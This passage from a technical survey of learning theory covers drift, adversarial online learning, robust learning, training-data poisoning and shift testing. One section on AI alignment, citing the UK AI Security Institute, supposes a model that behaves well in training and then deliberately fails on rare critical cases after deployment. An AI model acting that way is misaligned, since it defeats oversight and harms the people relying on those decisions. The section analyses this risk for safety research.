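where V is the variance of the number of errors in a block, divided by k. For a classifier with risk 0.1, V is at most 1.71 in the bed example, 19 times the variance for a single record. If we treat blocks of 100 records as independent, the two terms are 0.045 and 0.040 for 10,000 records, and 0.0045 and 0.0004 for a million. Hoeffding's inequality on the same blocks gives 0.122 and 0.012. The block length now appears only in the term that shrinks like 1/n.

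It is harder to keep this advantage for a whole class. The localisation argument for fast rates compares functions so close to the best one that the two terms become about equal, which brings the block length back. Ziemann and colleagues avoid this for squared loss. For a class with d parameters, they prove that the squared distance between ERM's choice and the best function in the class is at most a constant times

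V′ (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

once n is large enough. V′ is a variance term that reflects how the noise is actually correlated, so dependence may still be costly. However, slow mixing no longer divides the sample size by the block length. It only increases the number of examples needed before the bound applies. For linear regression with bounded noise, this number is at least a constant times k²(d + ln(1/δ)), or 130,000 times that constant for k = 100, d = 10 and δ = 0.05.

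The 2024 theorem requires the class to be convex or to contain the true regression function, whereas *Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) required the class to contain that function. The 2024 theorem also requires that functions close on average do not differ greatly on rare inputs.

These conditions exclude most classification problems. Squared loss equals the error count when predictions and labels are 0 or 1, but a class of classifiers is not convex, and it contains the true regression function only if the labels have no noise. Threshold classifiers also violate the condition on rare inputs, because thresholds of 90 and 90.001 give opposite labels to every reading between them, however rare such readings are. The preprint *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) uses a similar condition to get a bound whose leading term has the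 same order as for independent data. Without that condition, its bound multiplies the leading term by a block length.

*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) gives a bound that adds the mixing time to the required sample size instead of multiplying the two. But the bound relies on a very small training error, an essentially low-dimensional distribution and a stronger kind of mixing.

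*Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning* (Deb and Mukherjee, 2024) contains the closest result for noisy labels. It covers ERM with the error-counting loss under a margin condition equivalent to Massart's, for classes that contain the Bayes classifier but have infinite VC dimension. Dependence still slows the rate. If the logarithm of the number of sets needed to approximate the class at resolution u grows like u^(−3), and dependence between records a steps apart fades like 1/a, the excess risk is of order n^(−1/5), compared with n^(−1/4) for independent data. With 10,000 records, these rates are 0.16 and 0.10, ignoring constants. The theorem is asymptotic, and Deb and Mukherjee leave open whether the slower rate is unavoidable. A counterpart to the 2024 theorem for noisy labels and VC classes therefore still seems to be missing.

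### A distribution that keeps moving

Now suppose the patients are independent, but their distribution changes slightly from one patient to the next. Let Δ be the most that any classifier's risk can change in one step, and suppose the hospital trains on its latest r patients.

1. Training error estimates a classifier's average risk over the window, with a sampling error of order √(d/r).
2. The risk i patients ago differs from the current risk by at most iΔ, so the average over the window differs from the current risk by at most rΔ.
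3. The total error is therefore of order √(d/r) + rΔ. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second.
4. The terms are equal when r = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and each is then (dΔ)^(1/3).

For d = 10, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Δ | Window r | Each error term |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4,600 | 0.046 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21,500 | 0.022 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 0.010 |

A hospital with 60 new patients a day and Δ = 10⁻⁶ would use roughly the past year's records. The two terms then add up to 0.043. Their smallest possible sum is 0.041, reached with a window of about 13,600 patients. Older records don't help, so the bound does not go to zero however long the hospital has been collecting data. Halving the bound would require the drift to be eight times slower. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) credits Long (1998) with this rate and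 Barve and Long (1996) with the proof that no learner can improve on it in general.

The rate is better if a gradually changing classifier in the class determines the labels without noise. The current classifier then makes errors on at most a fraction rΔ of the window. Because the best risk is so low, the sampling error is of order √(rΔ · d/r) + d/r, up to logarithms. For Δ = 10⁻⁶, a window of √(d/Δ), or about 3,200 patients, gives an error of order √(dΔ), or 0.003.

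### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The hospital rarely knows Δ, and it cannot measure how far the current distribution has moved because it has only one patient from that distribution. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gave a method for the noiseless case that adapts to an unknown and changing rate of drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solved the problem for noisy labels.

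Their algorithm starts with a window of one patient. At each step, it compares the latest r patients with the latest 2r and finds the largest difference in any classifier's error rate. If that difference exceeds four times an allowance S(r) for sampling error, the algorithm stops and trains on the latest r. Otherwise it doubles the window and repeats the comparison. For many classes, including thresholds in both directions, ERM can do the comparison. The hospital flips the labels of the newer patients and looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on the combined data, because such a classifier does badly on the newer patients' real labels and well on the older patients' labels.

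The proof does not require an estimate of the drift. If the comparison finds little difference, doubling the window reduces sampling error by more than any drift it adds, so the bound does not worsen. If the comparison finds a large difference, some distribution in the longer window must be far from the current one, and every window at least that long has a weak guarantee. The chosen window's error is therefore within a constant factor of the best bound that any fixed window could give, apart from a term of order √((ln ln r)/r).

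The guarantee depends on the greatest distance from the current distribution within the window, not on the sum of the individual steps. If there is no drift, the algorithm can use all its data. With a million patients and d = 10, the sampling error is of order 0.003, whereas a learner that assumed Δ = 10⁻⁶ would use 21,500 patients and have an error of 0.022. The same is true if the distribution moves back and forth by Δ without going further away. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, for every learner, there is a sequence of distributions on which, with probability at least 1/8, its excess risk is at least a constant times the best trade-off.

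At ordinary sample sizes, the comparison detects only very large changes. The theory does not specify the constants in S(r) exactly, but even if they were √d and 1, S(r) would be 0.083 for r = 10,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm would stop only if some classifier's error rate differed by more than 0.67 between the newer and the older 10,000 patients. Computation is another limitation because exact ERM is intractable for many classes.

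*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), a preprint, studies computationally efficient learners when the best flat boundary moves. The additional error is again of order Δ^(1/3), up to a factor that depends on the problem, with windows of order Δ^(−2/3). Even without drift, if Massart's condition allows each label to be wrong with probability up to 0.2, getting the error rate much below 0.2 is computationally hard in general, although the best classifier's error rate may be far lower.

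A learner can give older records gradually less weight instead of using a sharp cut-off. Brock and Nagler allow both drift and dependence, and measure the effective sample size as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights on r records, the effective sample size is r. If each record's weight is 0.9999 times that of the next newer one, it approaches 20,000 as the number of records grows. Their bound on the learning error holds simultaneously for a family of weights, so the hospital may choose the weights by testing them on past data.

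One analysis measures drift by how much the best prediction rule changes, not by the largest change in any classifier's risk. For squared loss, covariate shift alone therefore adds no drift error. The theorem assumes that the distributions at different times are similar enough that two functions close under one are close under all the others.

### An opponent who chooses the next patient

Bounds for drift are useful only if the next patient comes from a distribution close to those of recent patients. Online learning does not require this. In each of T rounds, an opponent chooses a reading, the learner predicts a label, and the opponent then reveals the correct label. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number made by the best single classifier in the class on the same rounds.

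For a finite class of M classifiers, a simple method keeps regret low. Every classifier starts with the same weight, and each mistake reduces its weight by a fixed factor. The learner predicts 1 with a probability equal to the share of the total weight on classifiers that predict 1. With the right factor, its expected regret is at most

√( T ln M / 2 )

for every sequence, provided the opponent fixes each label before the learner makes its random choice. For 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, this is 186 extra mistakes, or 1.9 per cent of rounds. The ERM guarantee for 10,000 independent patients was an excess risk of 0.046, so for a finite class the opponent does not make the bound worse.

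For infinite classes, however, adversarial choice can make learning impossible. Suppose the threshold may be any real number between 0 and 100. As in the guessing game behind the universal rates, the opponent can keep halving the interval where the threshold may lie, and here it declares every prediction wrong. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, but some threshold in the remaining interval agrees with every label. Randomising its predictions helps the learner only a little. If the opponent chooses each label by tossing a coin, every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, while the best threshold still makes none.

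The Littlestone dimension measures how long an opponent can do this. It is the largest number of rounds for which the opponent can plan its inputs so that every sequence of labels agrees with some classifier in the class. Real-valued thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1. The 1,000 thresholds in steps of 0.1 have a Littlestone dimension of 9, because the opponent can halve the list only nine times. If some classifier in the class is always right, the Littlestone dimension is the smallest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee. Without that assumption, the best possible regret for a class with Littlestone dimension L is of order √(LT).

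(Thresholds at positive whole numbers have infinite Littlestone dimension too, although they have no infinite Littlestone tree. The opponent can plan a game of any finite length, but must fix the length in advance.)

### Opponents with limited precision

The attack on thresholds requires the adversary to choose readings with ever greater precision. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty studied smoothed adversaries, which cannot do this. In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses a distribution for the next reading, but that distribution cannot make any set of readings more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed base distribution does. This cap works like the limit W on density ratios, except that the distribution can change every round and depend on everything that has happened so far. The adversary can still choose the labels freely.

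Suppose the base distribution is uniform from 0 to 100 and σ = 0.1, so the opponent must spread each reading over a range of at least ten points. For 10,000 rounds, the learner can replace the infinite class with 100,000 evenly spaced thresholds. A reading falls into any given gap between neighbouring thresholds with probability at most 1/10,000, so each gap receives at most one reading on average over the game. With high probability, no gap receives more than a dozen. Any threshold gives the same labels as the nearest one on the list except within a single gap, so using the list adds at most about 12 mistakes. The formula for a finite class adds another 240, for a total of about 250, or 2.5 per cent of rounds.

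Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved a bound of this kind for every class of finite VC dimension, with regret of order √(dT) up to logarithms of T and 1/σ. The opponent can adapt to the learner's earlier predictions, so its readings are not independent. To handle this, they draw a batch of independent readings from the base distribution for each round. If each batch contains somewhat more than 1/σ readings, then with high probability they can simulate the opponent's choice by picking one of them. The opponent's readings then all lie within a larger independent sample, to which the usual VC argument applies.

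A regret bound compares the learner with one fixed classifier. If the correct rule reverses halfway through, that classifier may be wrong about half the time, and a learner with zero regret would make just as many errors. The learner must also receive the correct label after every prediction, which most methods for distribution shift do not require.

### Regret bounds and single errors

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have looked to online learning because it does not assume that training and test data match. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that concepts learned from examples may not carry over to new environments. She points out that online learning allows even an adversarial process to generate the data. However, a regret bound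 limits only the number of errors, not when they occur, so one may fall on a pivotal decision.

Suppose one of the 10,000 decisions matters 10,000 times as much as any other. The learner can get that decision wrong and still satisfy the finite-class bound of 186 extra mistakes. Weighting the decision by its importance does not help, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss in a round. The bound becomes 1.86 million, while the total loss cannot exceed about 20,000.

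Taylor also considers active learning, in which the learner asks for the correct label on inputs where the remaining classifiers disagree. If each question rules out half of them, ten questions are enough to find the correct one among 1,000 thresholds, and the learner could do this before it makes any important decision. But for some classes, no question rules out half the candidates. In the earlier example with 1,401 villages, each classifier flags a single village, so asking about a village that the correct classifier does not flag rules out only one candidate. Taylor calls this a serious problem and doesn't claim to solve it.

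In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the same concern about training AI systems. It says online training can reduce distribution shift but gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors remain possible. AISI notes a similar limit for some methods of overseeing AI systems, such as prover-estimator debate, which guarantees a property like honesty in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. It asks whether developers can keep the error rate at ε after deployment, and how to limit what a system can do in the remaining cases.

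Such a guarantee is even weaker if the system can influence which cases fail. Suppose one case in 10,000 is critical. Under the i.i.d. assumption, if errors are unrelated to importance, a system with an error rate of 0.01 gets a critical case wrong one time in a hundred. AISI also considers models that behave as intended during training and pursue harmful goals only after deployment. If capable enough, such a model might recognise the critical case and deliberately fail on it. If it handled the other 9,999 cases correctly, its error rate would be 0.0001 and its regret against a perfect classifier would be 1.

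One of AISI's open questions is whether developers could apply methods like online training to candidate actions before the system carries them out. An error would then lead to a correction instead of harm, but only if the overseer could recognise a bad action in advance.

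## Tampered test inputs and tampered training examples

An adversary who chooses the next patient can make some classes impossible to learn. Even when patients arrive at random from P, an adversary can do damage by tampering with their records. If it alters only the test readings, taken once the classifier is in use, a learner with enough clean training data can get arbitrarily close to the best classifier in the class. Some of the damage remains, however much data there is, if the adversary alters the training sample.

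### Robust risk

Suppose the adversary can change each test reading by up to 0.5. It can then turn a reading x into any reading in a set U(x), which here runs from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5. The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that a patient drawn from P has a reading x for which h mislabels at least one member of U(x). The 0.5 limit applies to each patient separately, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average change.

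If readings are spread evenly between 80 and 100, and patients need intensive care exactly when their reading is below 90, a threshold of 90 has zero risk. Its robust risk is 0.05, because the adversary can push any reading between 89.5 and 90.5 across the threshold. No other threshold has a lower robust risk. A class is robustly realisable if some classifier in it has zero robust risk. For thresholds, this would require a gap one point wide with almost no patients in it.

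Robust ERM chooses the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. A classifier makes a robust error on an example if some allowed change to the input would cause it to misclassify that example. Adversarial training, a common defence for neural networks, approximates robust ERM by training the network on altered versions of the training examples.

The earlier guarantee for a finite class applies unchanged, because each patient still contributes a 0 or a 1. With 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 patients, the bound on the gap between robust training error and robust risk is again 0.023. A guarantee is also possible for real-valued thresholds, because each patient's robust error changes only once as the threshold rises, so n patients can produce at most n + 1 patterns of robust errors.

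### A class that defeats every proper learner

Other classes can produce far more patterns of robust errors than of ordinary errors. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) uses this difference to construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn. The construction works as follows for a training sample of 10,000 patients.

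1. Take 30,000 possible readings, so far apart that no altered reading could have come from two of them.
2. Each classifier predicts 1 everywhere except at 10,000 weak points, where it predicts 0. Each weak point is an altered version of a different reading. There is a classifier for every choice of 10,000 readings, and no two classifiers share a weak point.
3. Only 20,000 of the readings occur among patients, all equally often, and every patient has label 1. The hospital does not know which readings these are. One classifier has all its weak points next to the 10,000 readings that never occur, so its robust risk is zero.

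The VC dimension is 1 because at most one classifier predicts 0 at any given input. To label two inputs in every possible way, the class would need two classifiers that predict 0 at the same input.

Every classifier labels all unaltered readings correctly, so ordinary learning is trivial. But a proper learner must choose a classifier with 10,000 weak points. The learner can keep these away from the roughly 7,900 different readings in its sample. Of the other 22,100 readings, about 12,100 occur among patients, but the sample doesn't show which. So about 55 per cent of the weak points will be next to readings that occur, giving an average robust risk of about 0.27. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every proper learner, some choice of the 20,000 readings that occur leads to a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

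With more patients, the hospital could learn this class. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine the constructions for all sample sizes into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, in which the classifiers built for one sample size err on the readings used for the others. No fixed number of examples is enough for a proper learner, such as robust ERM, to robustly learn the combined class under every distribution.

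An improper learner can avoid the problem by predicting 1 for every patient. In the 10,000-patient construction, a majority vote of any three different classifiers also makes no robust errors, because no two of them share a weak point.

The construction needs a huge number of possible alterations to give each classifier its own weak points. If the adversary has at most K options for each input, robust ERM needs only about (d ln K)/ε examples in the robustly realisable case, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser (2026) credits this result to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour in the preprint *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. If the hospital records readings to one decimal place and the adversary can change them by up to 0.5, K is 11 and ln K is about 2.4.

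### From an exponential bound to the classical rate

In the same 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any U. Their learner runs robust ERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

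The sample size in the bound grows with d times the dual VC dimension, d*. The dual VC dimension is the largest number of classifiers in the class that can produce every possible combination of predictions as the input varies. d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so for d = 10 the bound may contain a factor of 20,470 instead of 10. The learner also runs robust ERM about n^d times, which is 10^40 for d = 10 and n = 10,000 patients.

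A preprint by Montasser removed the exponential factor in August 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently did the same in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, a preprint that appeared in September. The table gives the number of examples needed for an excess robust risk of ε, omitting constants and any terms that depend on δ.

| Work | Robustly realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
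| Montasser and colleagues | d·d*/ε, times a logarithm | d·d*/ε², times logarithms |
| Montasser | d/ε | d/ε², times logarithms |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | d/ε | d/ε² |

The logarithms in Montasser's agnostic bound make a large difference at ordinary sample sizes. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound on excess robust risk is of order 0.29 with them and 0.032 without. Hanneke and Shaeiri also prove a sharper bound that improves when the lowest robust risk in the class is small and has the same form as the best bound for learning without an adversary. No learner can improve on these rates for every U, because one possible U allows the adversary no changes.

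These rates are for the worst distribution, but robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite an example by Schmidt and colleagues in which each label has a bell-shaped distribution over k measurements. Ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples there, whereas robust learning needs at least about √k/ln k.

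Robust learning can also be easier than ordinary learning. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same label can avoid robust errors, so the learner only has to find out which label is more common, even if the class has infinite VC dimension.

### Voting over random subsets

In the robustly realisable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, runs robust ERM on every subset of the training sample and takes a majority vote of the 2^n resulting classifiers. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each patient to decide whether to include that patient, and predicting the label that the resulting classifier is more likely to give.

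Their proof removes one patient at a time and takes the vote over the remaining patients. Let q be the number of patients for whom the vote without them mislabels some altered version of their reading. For each of these patients, fix one such altered reading.

1. At least half of the classifiers trained without the patient mislabel this altered reading. Since half of all subsets omit the patient, at least a quarter of all 2^n classifiers mislabel it.
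2. On average, a classifier therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q altered readings. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the classifiers mislabel q/5 or more of them.
3. Robust ERM makes no robust errors on its own training subset. A classifier can therefore mislabel a particular group of q/5 altered readings only if its subset omits all the patients they came from. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so.
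4. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on q fixed readings. The fraction of classifiers that mislabel at least q/5 of them is therefore at most (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5). If q were larger than 60d, this would be less than 1/16, so q is at most 60d.

By the earlier leave-one-out argument, the expected robust risk of a vote trained on n − 1 patients is at most 60d/n. For n = 10,000, this bound is 0.006 when d = 1 and 0.06 when d = 10, so the constant is small enough for the bound to be useful.

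The argument works because it fixes one altered reading per patient before counting patterns, which lets the ordinary VC dimension limit their number. A single classifier can misclassify some altered readings, but a vote among classifiers fails only on those that many of them get wrong.

To get a bound that holds with high probability, the learner takes another vote over predictors trained on growing portions of the data. In the agnostic case, it averages their scores and chooses a cut-off on separate data, as Mathiasen and colleagues' learner does. Hanneke and Shaeiri do not specify the constant in these bounds. Montasser's learner also takes a vote over robust ERM classifiers, but trains them on samples drawn with replacement.

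### Known alterations and computing cost

The guarantee assumes that the training records are genuine, that patients are drawn independently from P before the adversary changes their readings, and that the learner knows U. A classifier trained for changes of up to 0.5 has no guarantee against changes of 0.6. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, consider this dependence on one set of changes a major drawback because a real learner cannot know the set.

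Running robust ERM on all 2^10,000 subsets is impossible. In the robustly realisable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a random selection of subsets is enough. Each portion of the data requires on the order of d* + ln(n/δ) subsets. For classifiers with a flat boundary, d* is about the same as d, but for some classes it is exponential in d.

Montasser proves that learners that can search the class only by running robust ERM sometimes need at least d* runs. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any such learner that uses fewer runs can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. For d = 10, that is at least 2,047 runs, whereas a vote of three ERM classifiers is enough for an optimal rate without an adversary.

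Each run must also find an exact minimiser, but adversarial training only approximates one. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite evidence that further adversarial training can lower a network's robust training loss while worsening its robust performance on new data. They suggest that combining several networks trained on random subsets might help, but have not tested this.

Learning with tolerance allows a simpler method. It compares the learner's error against the real adversary with the error of the best classifier in the class against a slightly stronger one. If the real adversary can change readings by 0.5 and the tolerance is γ = 0.1, the stronger one can change them by up to 0.55. When some classifier in the class has no robust errors even against the stronger adversary, Ashtiani and colleagues run robust ERM once for changes of 0.55, then label each test reading with the resulting classifier's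 majority prediction over the points within 0.05 of it. This smoothing removes isolated weak points like those in the 2019 construction.

Their sample size is linear in d but also grows with the number of inputs k and with ln(1/γ). For d = 10, k = 20 and γ = 0.1, these two terms multiply the sample size by about 50, ignoring constants. The two 2026 preprints avoid this factor and need no tolerance, but the smoothing method runs robust ERM only once. Its output is not in the class either, and Ashtiani and colleagues prove that proper learners, whose output must be in the class, can fail even with tolerance.

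### Malicious and nasty noise

Now suppose the test readings are genuine, but an adversary can corrupt a share η of the training sample. (This η is a single number, unrelated to the label probability η(x).) Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two standard models:

- Under malicious noise, each training example independently has probability η of falling into the adversary's hands. The adversary can replace it with any reading and any label.
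- Under nasty noise, the adversary first sees the whole sample and then chooses which examples to corrupt. The number it may corrupt varies as if each example had been selected with probability η.

With 10,000 patients and η = 0.01, the adversary corrupts about 100 records in either case. Under malicious noise, those records are selected at random, so the adversary cannot choose to remove the most informative patients. Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) analysed it in detail. The adversary in that paper has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm.

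### An error rate that more data cannot remove

Suppose 1.01 per cent of patients have a recorded reading of exactly 90.0. These patients all have the same label, but the hospital does not know which. It knows the correct label for every other reading. The correct rule therefore has a threshold of either 90.0 or 90.1.

Under malicious noise with η = 0.01, about 9,900 of 10,000 records are genuine, and about 100 of these have a reading of 90.0. The adversary gives each of the other 100 or so records a reading of 90.0 and the wrong label. The hospital then sees both labels equally often at that reading, whichever rule is correct. Any classifier that gives a fixed prediction there is wrong under one of the two rules, and its risk is then 0.0101. With a million patients, the hospital would see about 10,000 records with each label at that reading and still could not tell which rule is correct.

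In general, let p be the probability of the disputed reading. Genuine records with this reading make up a share (1 − η)p of the sample, and the adversary can match them with its own share η if

(1 − η)p = η, that is, p = η/(1 − η)

Blanc and colleagues credit this floor to Kearns and Li. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the equivalent limit that no learner can guarantee a risk of ε for a nontrivial class if η is at least ε/(1 + ε). Setting ε to 0.0101 gives η = 0.01, as in the example.

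Nasty noise raises the floor on risk to 2η, a result that Blanc and colleagues attribute to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. If 2 per cent of patients have the disputed reading, the sample contains about 200 of them. The adversary can flip the labels of half of these patients, which again leaves the hospital with equal numbers of each label. A classifier that gives a fixed prediction for patients with this reading can therefore have a risk of 0.02.

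These floors apply to classifiers that always give the same answer for the same reading. A classifier that tossed a coin for each patient with a reading of 90.0 would halve its worst-case risk in both examples.

The floor exists because the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one reading. If 1 per cent of labels were flipped at random instead, only about one of the 100 patients with a reading of 90.0 would have the wrong label, and a majority vote would reveal the correct one.

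### The floor and the oracle inequality

With unlimited data, ERM reaches both floors when the class contains a perfect classifier. Under malicious noise, the perfect classifier is wrong only on the adversary's records, which make up a share of at most η. A classifier with risk r is wrong on about (1 − η)r of all records even if it agrees with every record from the adversary. ERM can therefore return it only if (1 − η)r ≤ η, or r ≤ η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, the adversary can lower a bad classifier's error rate on the sample by at most η and raise the perfect classifier's from 0 to at most η, so ERM can return the bad classifier only if r ≤ 2η.

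With a finite sample and no perfect classifier, we can add the corruption to the earlier three-step proof for ERM. If the adversary changes a share η of the records, no classifier's training error changes by more than η. The middle step still holds for the corrupted sample, and each outer step costs η more:

R_P(ĥ) ≤ (lowest risk in the class) + 2ε + 2η

For 1,000 thresholds, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the term 2ε is 0.046 with 10,000 patients and 0.0046 with a million, while 2η is 0.02 in both cases. As n grows, 2ε shrinks to zero and 2η remains. The basic oracle inequality for penalised ERM also has 2η added to its bound, whatever the penalties are.

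Getting very close to the floor also requires a large sample. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, prove that, up to logarithmic factors, a learner needs at least about

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples under malicious noise, where Δ is the difference between the limit ε/(1 + ε) and the actual corruption rate. For d = 10 and η = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is about 1,300 examples for a risk of 0.02, 26,000 for 0.011 and 1.2 million for 0.0102.

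Hold-out selection is also less reliable under nasty noise. An adversary that sees the whole sample can use the training records to decide how to corrupt the held-out ones, so the fitted classifiers and the test set are no longer independent. Blanc and colleagues replace the usual hold-out comparison with a more careful procedure that turns a learner with low average error into one whose error is, with high probability, only slightly higher.

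### Which learners are computationally efficient

The argument for ERM doesn't account for the time needed to find the classifier with the fewest errors. For some classes, running time isn't an obstacle. For example, Kearns and Li gave an efficient algorithm for rules that depend only on how many of a patient's yes-or-no features are present. It tolerates the highest possible rate of malicious noise and uses an optimal number of examples.

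For rules that require every condition on a list to hold, they found evidence that efficient algorithms cannot tolerate as much tampering as is possible in principle. An efficient algorithm that outputs such a rule and tolerates nearly the highest possible rate of tampering would also improve on the best approximation then known for set cover, a standard problem in combinatorial optimisation. That approximation came from a simple greedy method.

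According to Blanc and colleagues, Kearns and Li also showed how to convert an efficient learner that needs m clean examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (ln m)/m. For m = 10,000, this rate is about 0.0009, ignoring constants. Without the conversion, the learner is safe only if its sample probably contains no corrupted examples, which requires a rate well below 0.0001.

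Blanc and colleagues extend such results to nasty noise. If an efficient algorithm achieves a risk of ε for every distribution under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm achieves

1.01 · [ε(1 − η) + η]

under nasty noise at the same rate. For η = 0.01 and the lowest possible ε of 0.0101, this is 0.0202, almost exactly 2η. The new algorithm uses randomised predictions, and it is open whether an equally good result is possible without them.

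The equivalence fails when the algorithm only has to work for one fixed distribution. Blanc and colleagues show this by assuming that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. For any factor r, however large, there is then a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

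The gap between malicious and nasty noise is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding two examples with the same input and opposite labels to the sample doesn't change their output. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c < 1/2, with almost the same error.

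### Poisoning with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the adversary adds only correctly labeled training examples. These examples can still influence which classifier the learner chooses, and checking their labels would not reveal the attack.

When the class contains a perfect classifier, these additions don't weaken the ordinary guarantee for ERM. With high probability, every classifier that fits the n genuine patients has risk at most ln(M/δ)/n. The perfect classifier still fits all the data after the additions, so ERM still chooses a classifier that makes no errors on the genuine patients. This argument doesn't extend directly to the majority votes that achieve optimal rates, because the proofs of those rates require all the examples to be independent.

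However, the adversary can choose which patients the classifier gets wrong. In the earlier village example, ERM flags the first village on a fixed list that is missing from the records. Suppose 14,000 villages send patients, while the village ERM should flag sends none and is last on the list. A sample of 10,000 patients then includes no one from about 6,850 of the villages that send patients. By adding up to 100 correctly labelled patients, the adversary can make ERM flag any one of the first 101 missing villages. The risk is still 1 in 14,000, but the classifier mislabels every patient from the village the adversary chose.

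If no classifier in the class is perfect, an adversary can also raise ERM's risk by adding correctly labelled examples. In the earlier example where patients below 90 or above 95 need intensive care, suppose 25.5 per cent of readings are from 90 to 95 and 24.5 per cent are above 95. A threshold of 90 misclassifies patients above 95, so its risk is 0.245. A threshold of 100 misclassifies patients from 90 to 95, so its risk is 0.255. In a typical sample of 9,900 genuine patients, the threshold of 90 makes about 99 fewer errors than the threshold of 100. If the adversary adds 100 correctly labelled patients with readings above 95, ERM will switch to the threshold of 100, which increases its risk by 0.01.

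## Testing for harmful shift and abstaining

The methods so far label every patient, and the hospital gets no warning if their assumptions about the new ward are wrong. In the first section's example, thresholds of 50 and 85 fit the training records equally well but disagree about every patient in the new ward, so any learner that must label everyone is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A learner can avoid this if it is allowed to refuse to certify its classifier for the ward or to refuse to predict for particular patients.

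### Accepting or rejecting a whole ward

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a model for the first option, known as TDS learning. The learner receives labelled patients from P and unlabelled patients from Q. It then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. If one classifier in the class gives the correct label for every patient in both places, the learner must meet two conditions:

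- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target risk of at most ε.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness requires no assumption about the target inputs. In the example, the learner receives the same data whether the correct threshold is 50 or 85, so for ε below 1/2 the learner can accept with probability at most 2δ. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects.

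A test without target labels cannot detect concept shift. In the earlier concept-shift table, the readings have the same distribution in both places, so the learner must accept with high probability, although the classifier's risk rises from 0.16 to 0.23. When no classifier is perfect in both places, the guarantee must therefore depend on the joint error J, the lowest sum of source and target risk that any classifier in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no TDS learner can avoid a term proportional to J.

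The discrepancy bound already gives the hospital a valid test, which is to accept whenever its estimate of the distance D is small. But all known algorithms for computing D take exponential time even for classifiers with a flat boundary. The goal of TDS learning is to find faster tests, usually by assuming that the source inputs have a known distribution such as a Gaussian.

### Flat boundaries and Gaussian inputs

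Suppose the hospital records k measurements, scaled so that they follow a standard Gaussian distribution among source patients, and the correct rule is a halfspace, meaning that its boundary is flat. If the boundary passes through the centre, the learner can proceed in three steps.

1. It uses the source data to find the boundary's direction to within a small angle.
2. It marks the region where boundaries within that angle disagree. Everywhere else, it knows the correct label.
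3. It counts the target patients in that region and accepts if their share is small enough.

With two measurements per patient and an uncertainty of 0.01 radians, the region contains 0.6 per cent of source patients. With 100 measurements and the same uncertainty, it contains about 8 per cent, so the learner needs to estimate the direction more accurately. The target risk is at most the share of the ward's patients who fall in this region, however much the distribution has changed elsewhere.

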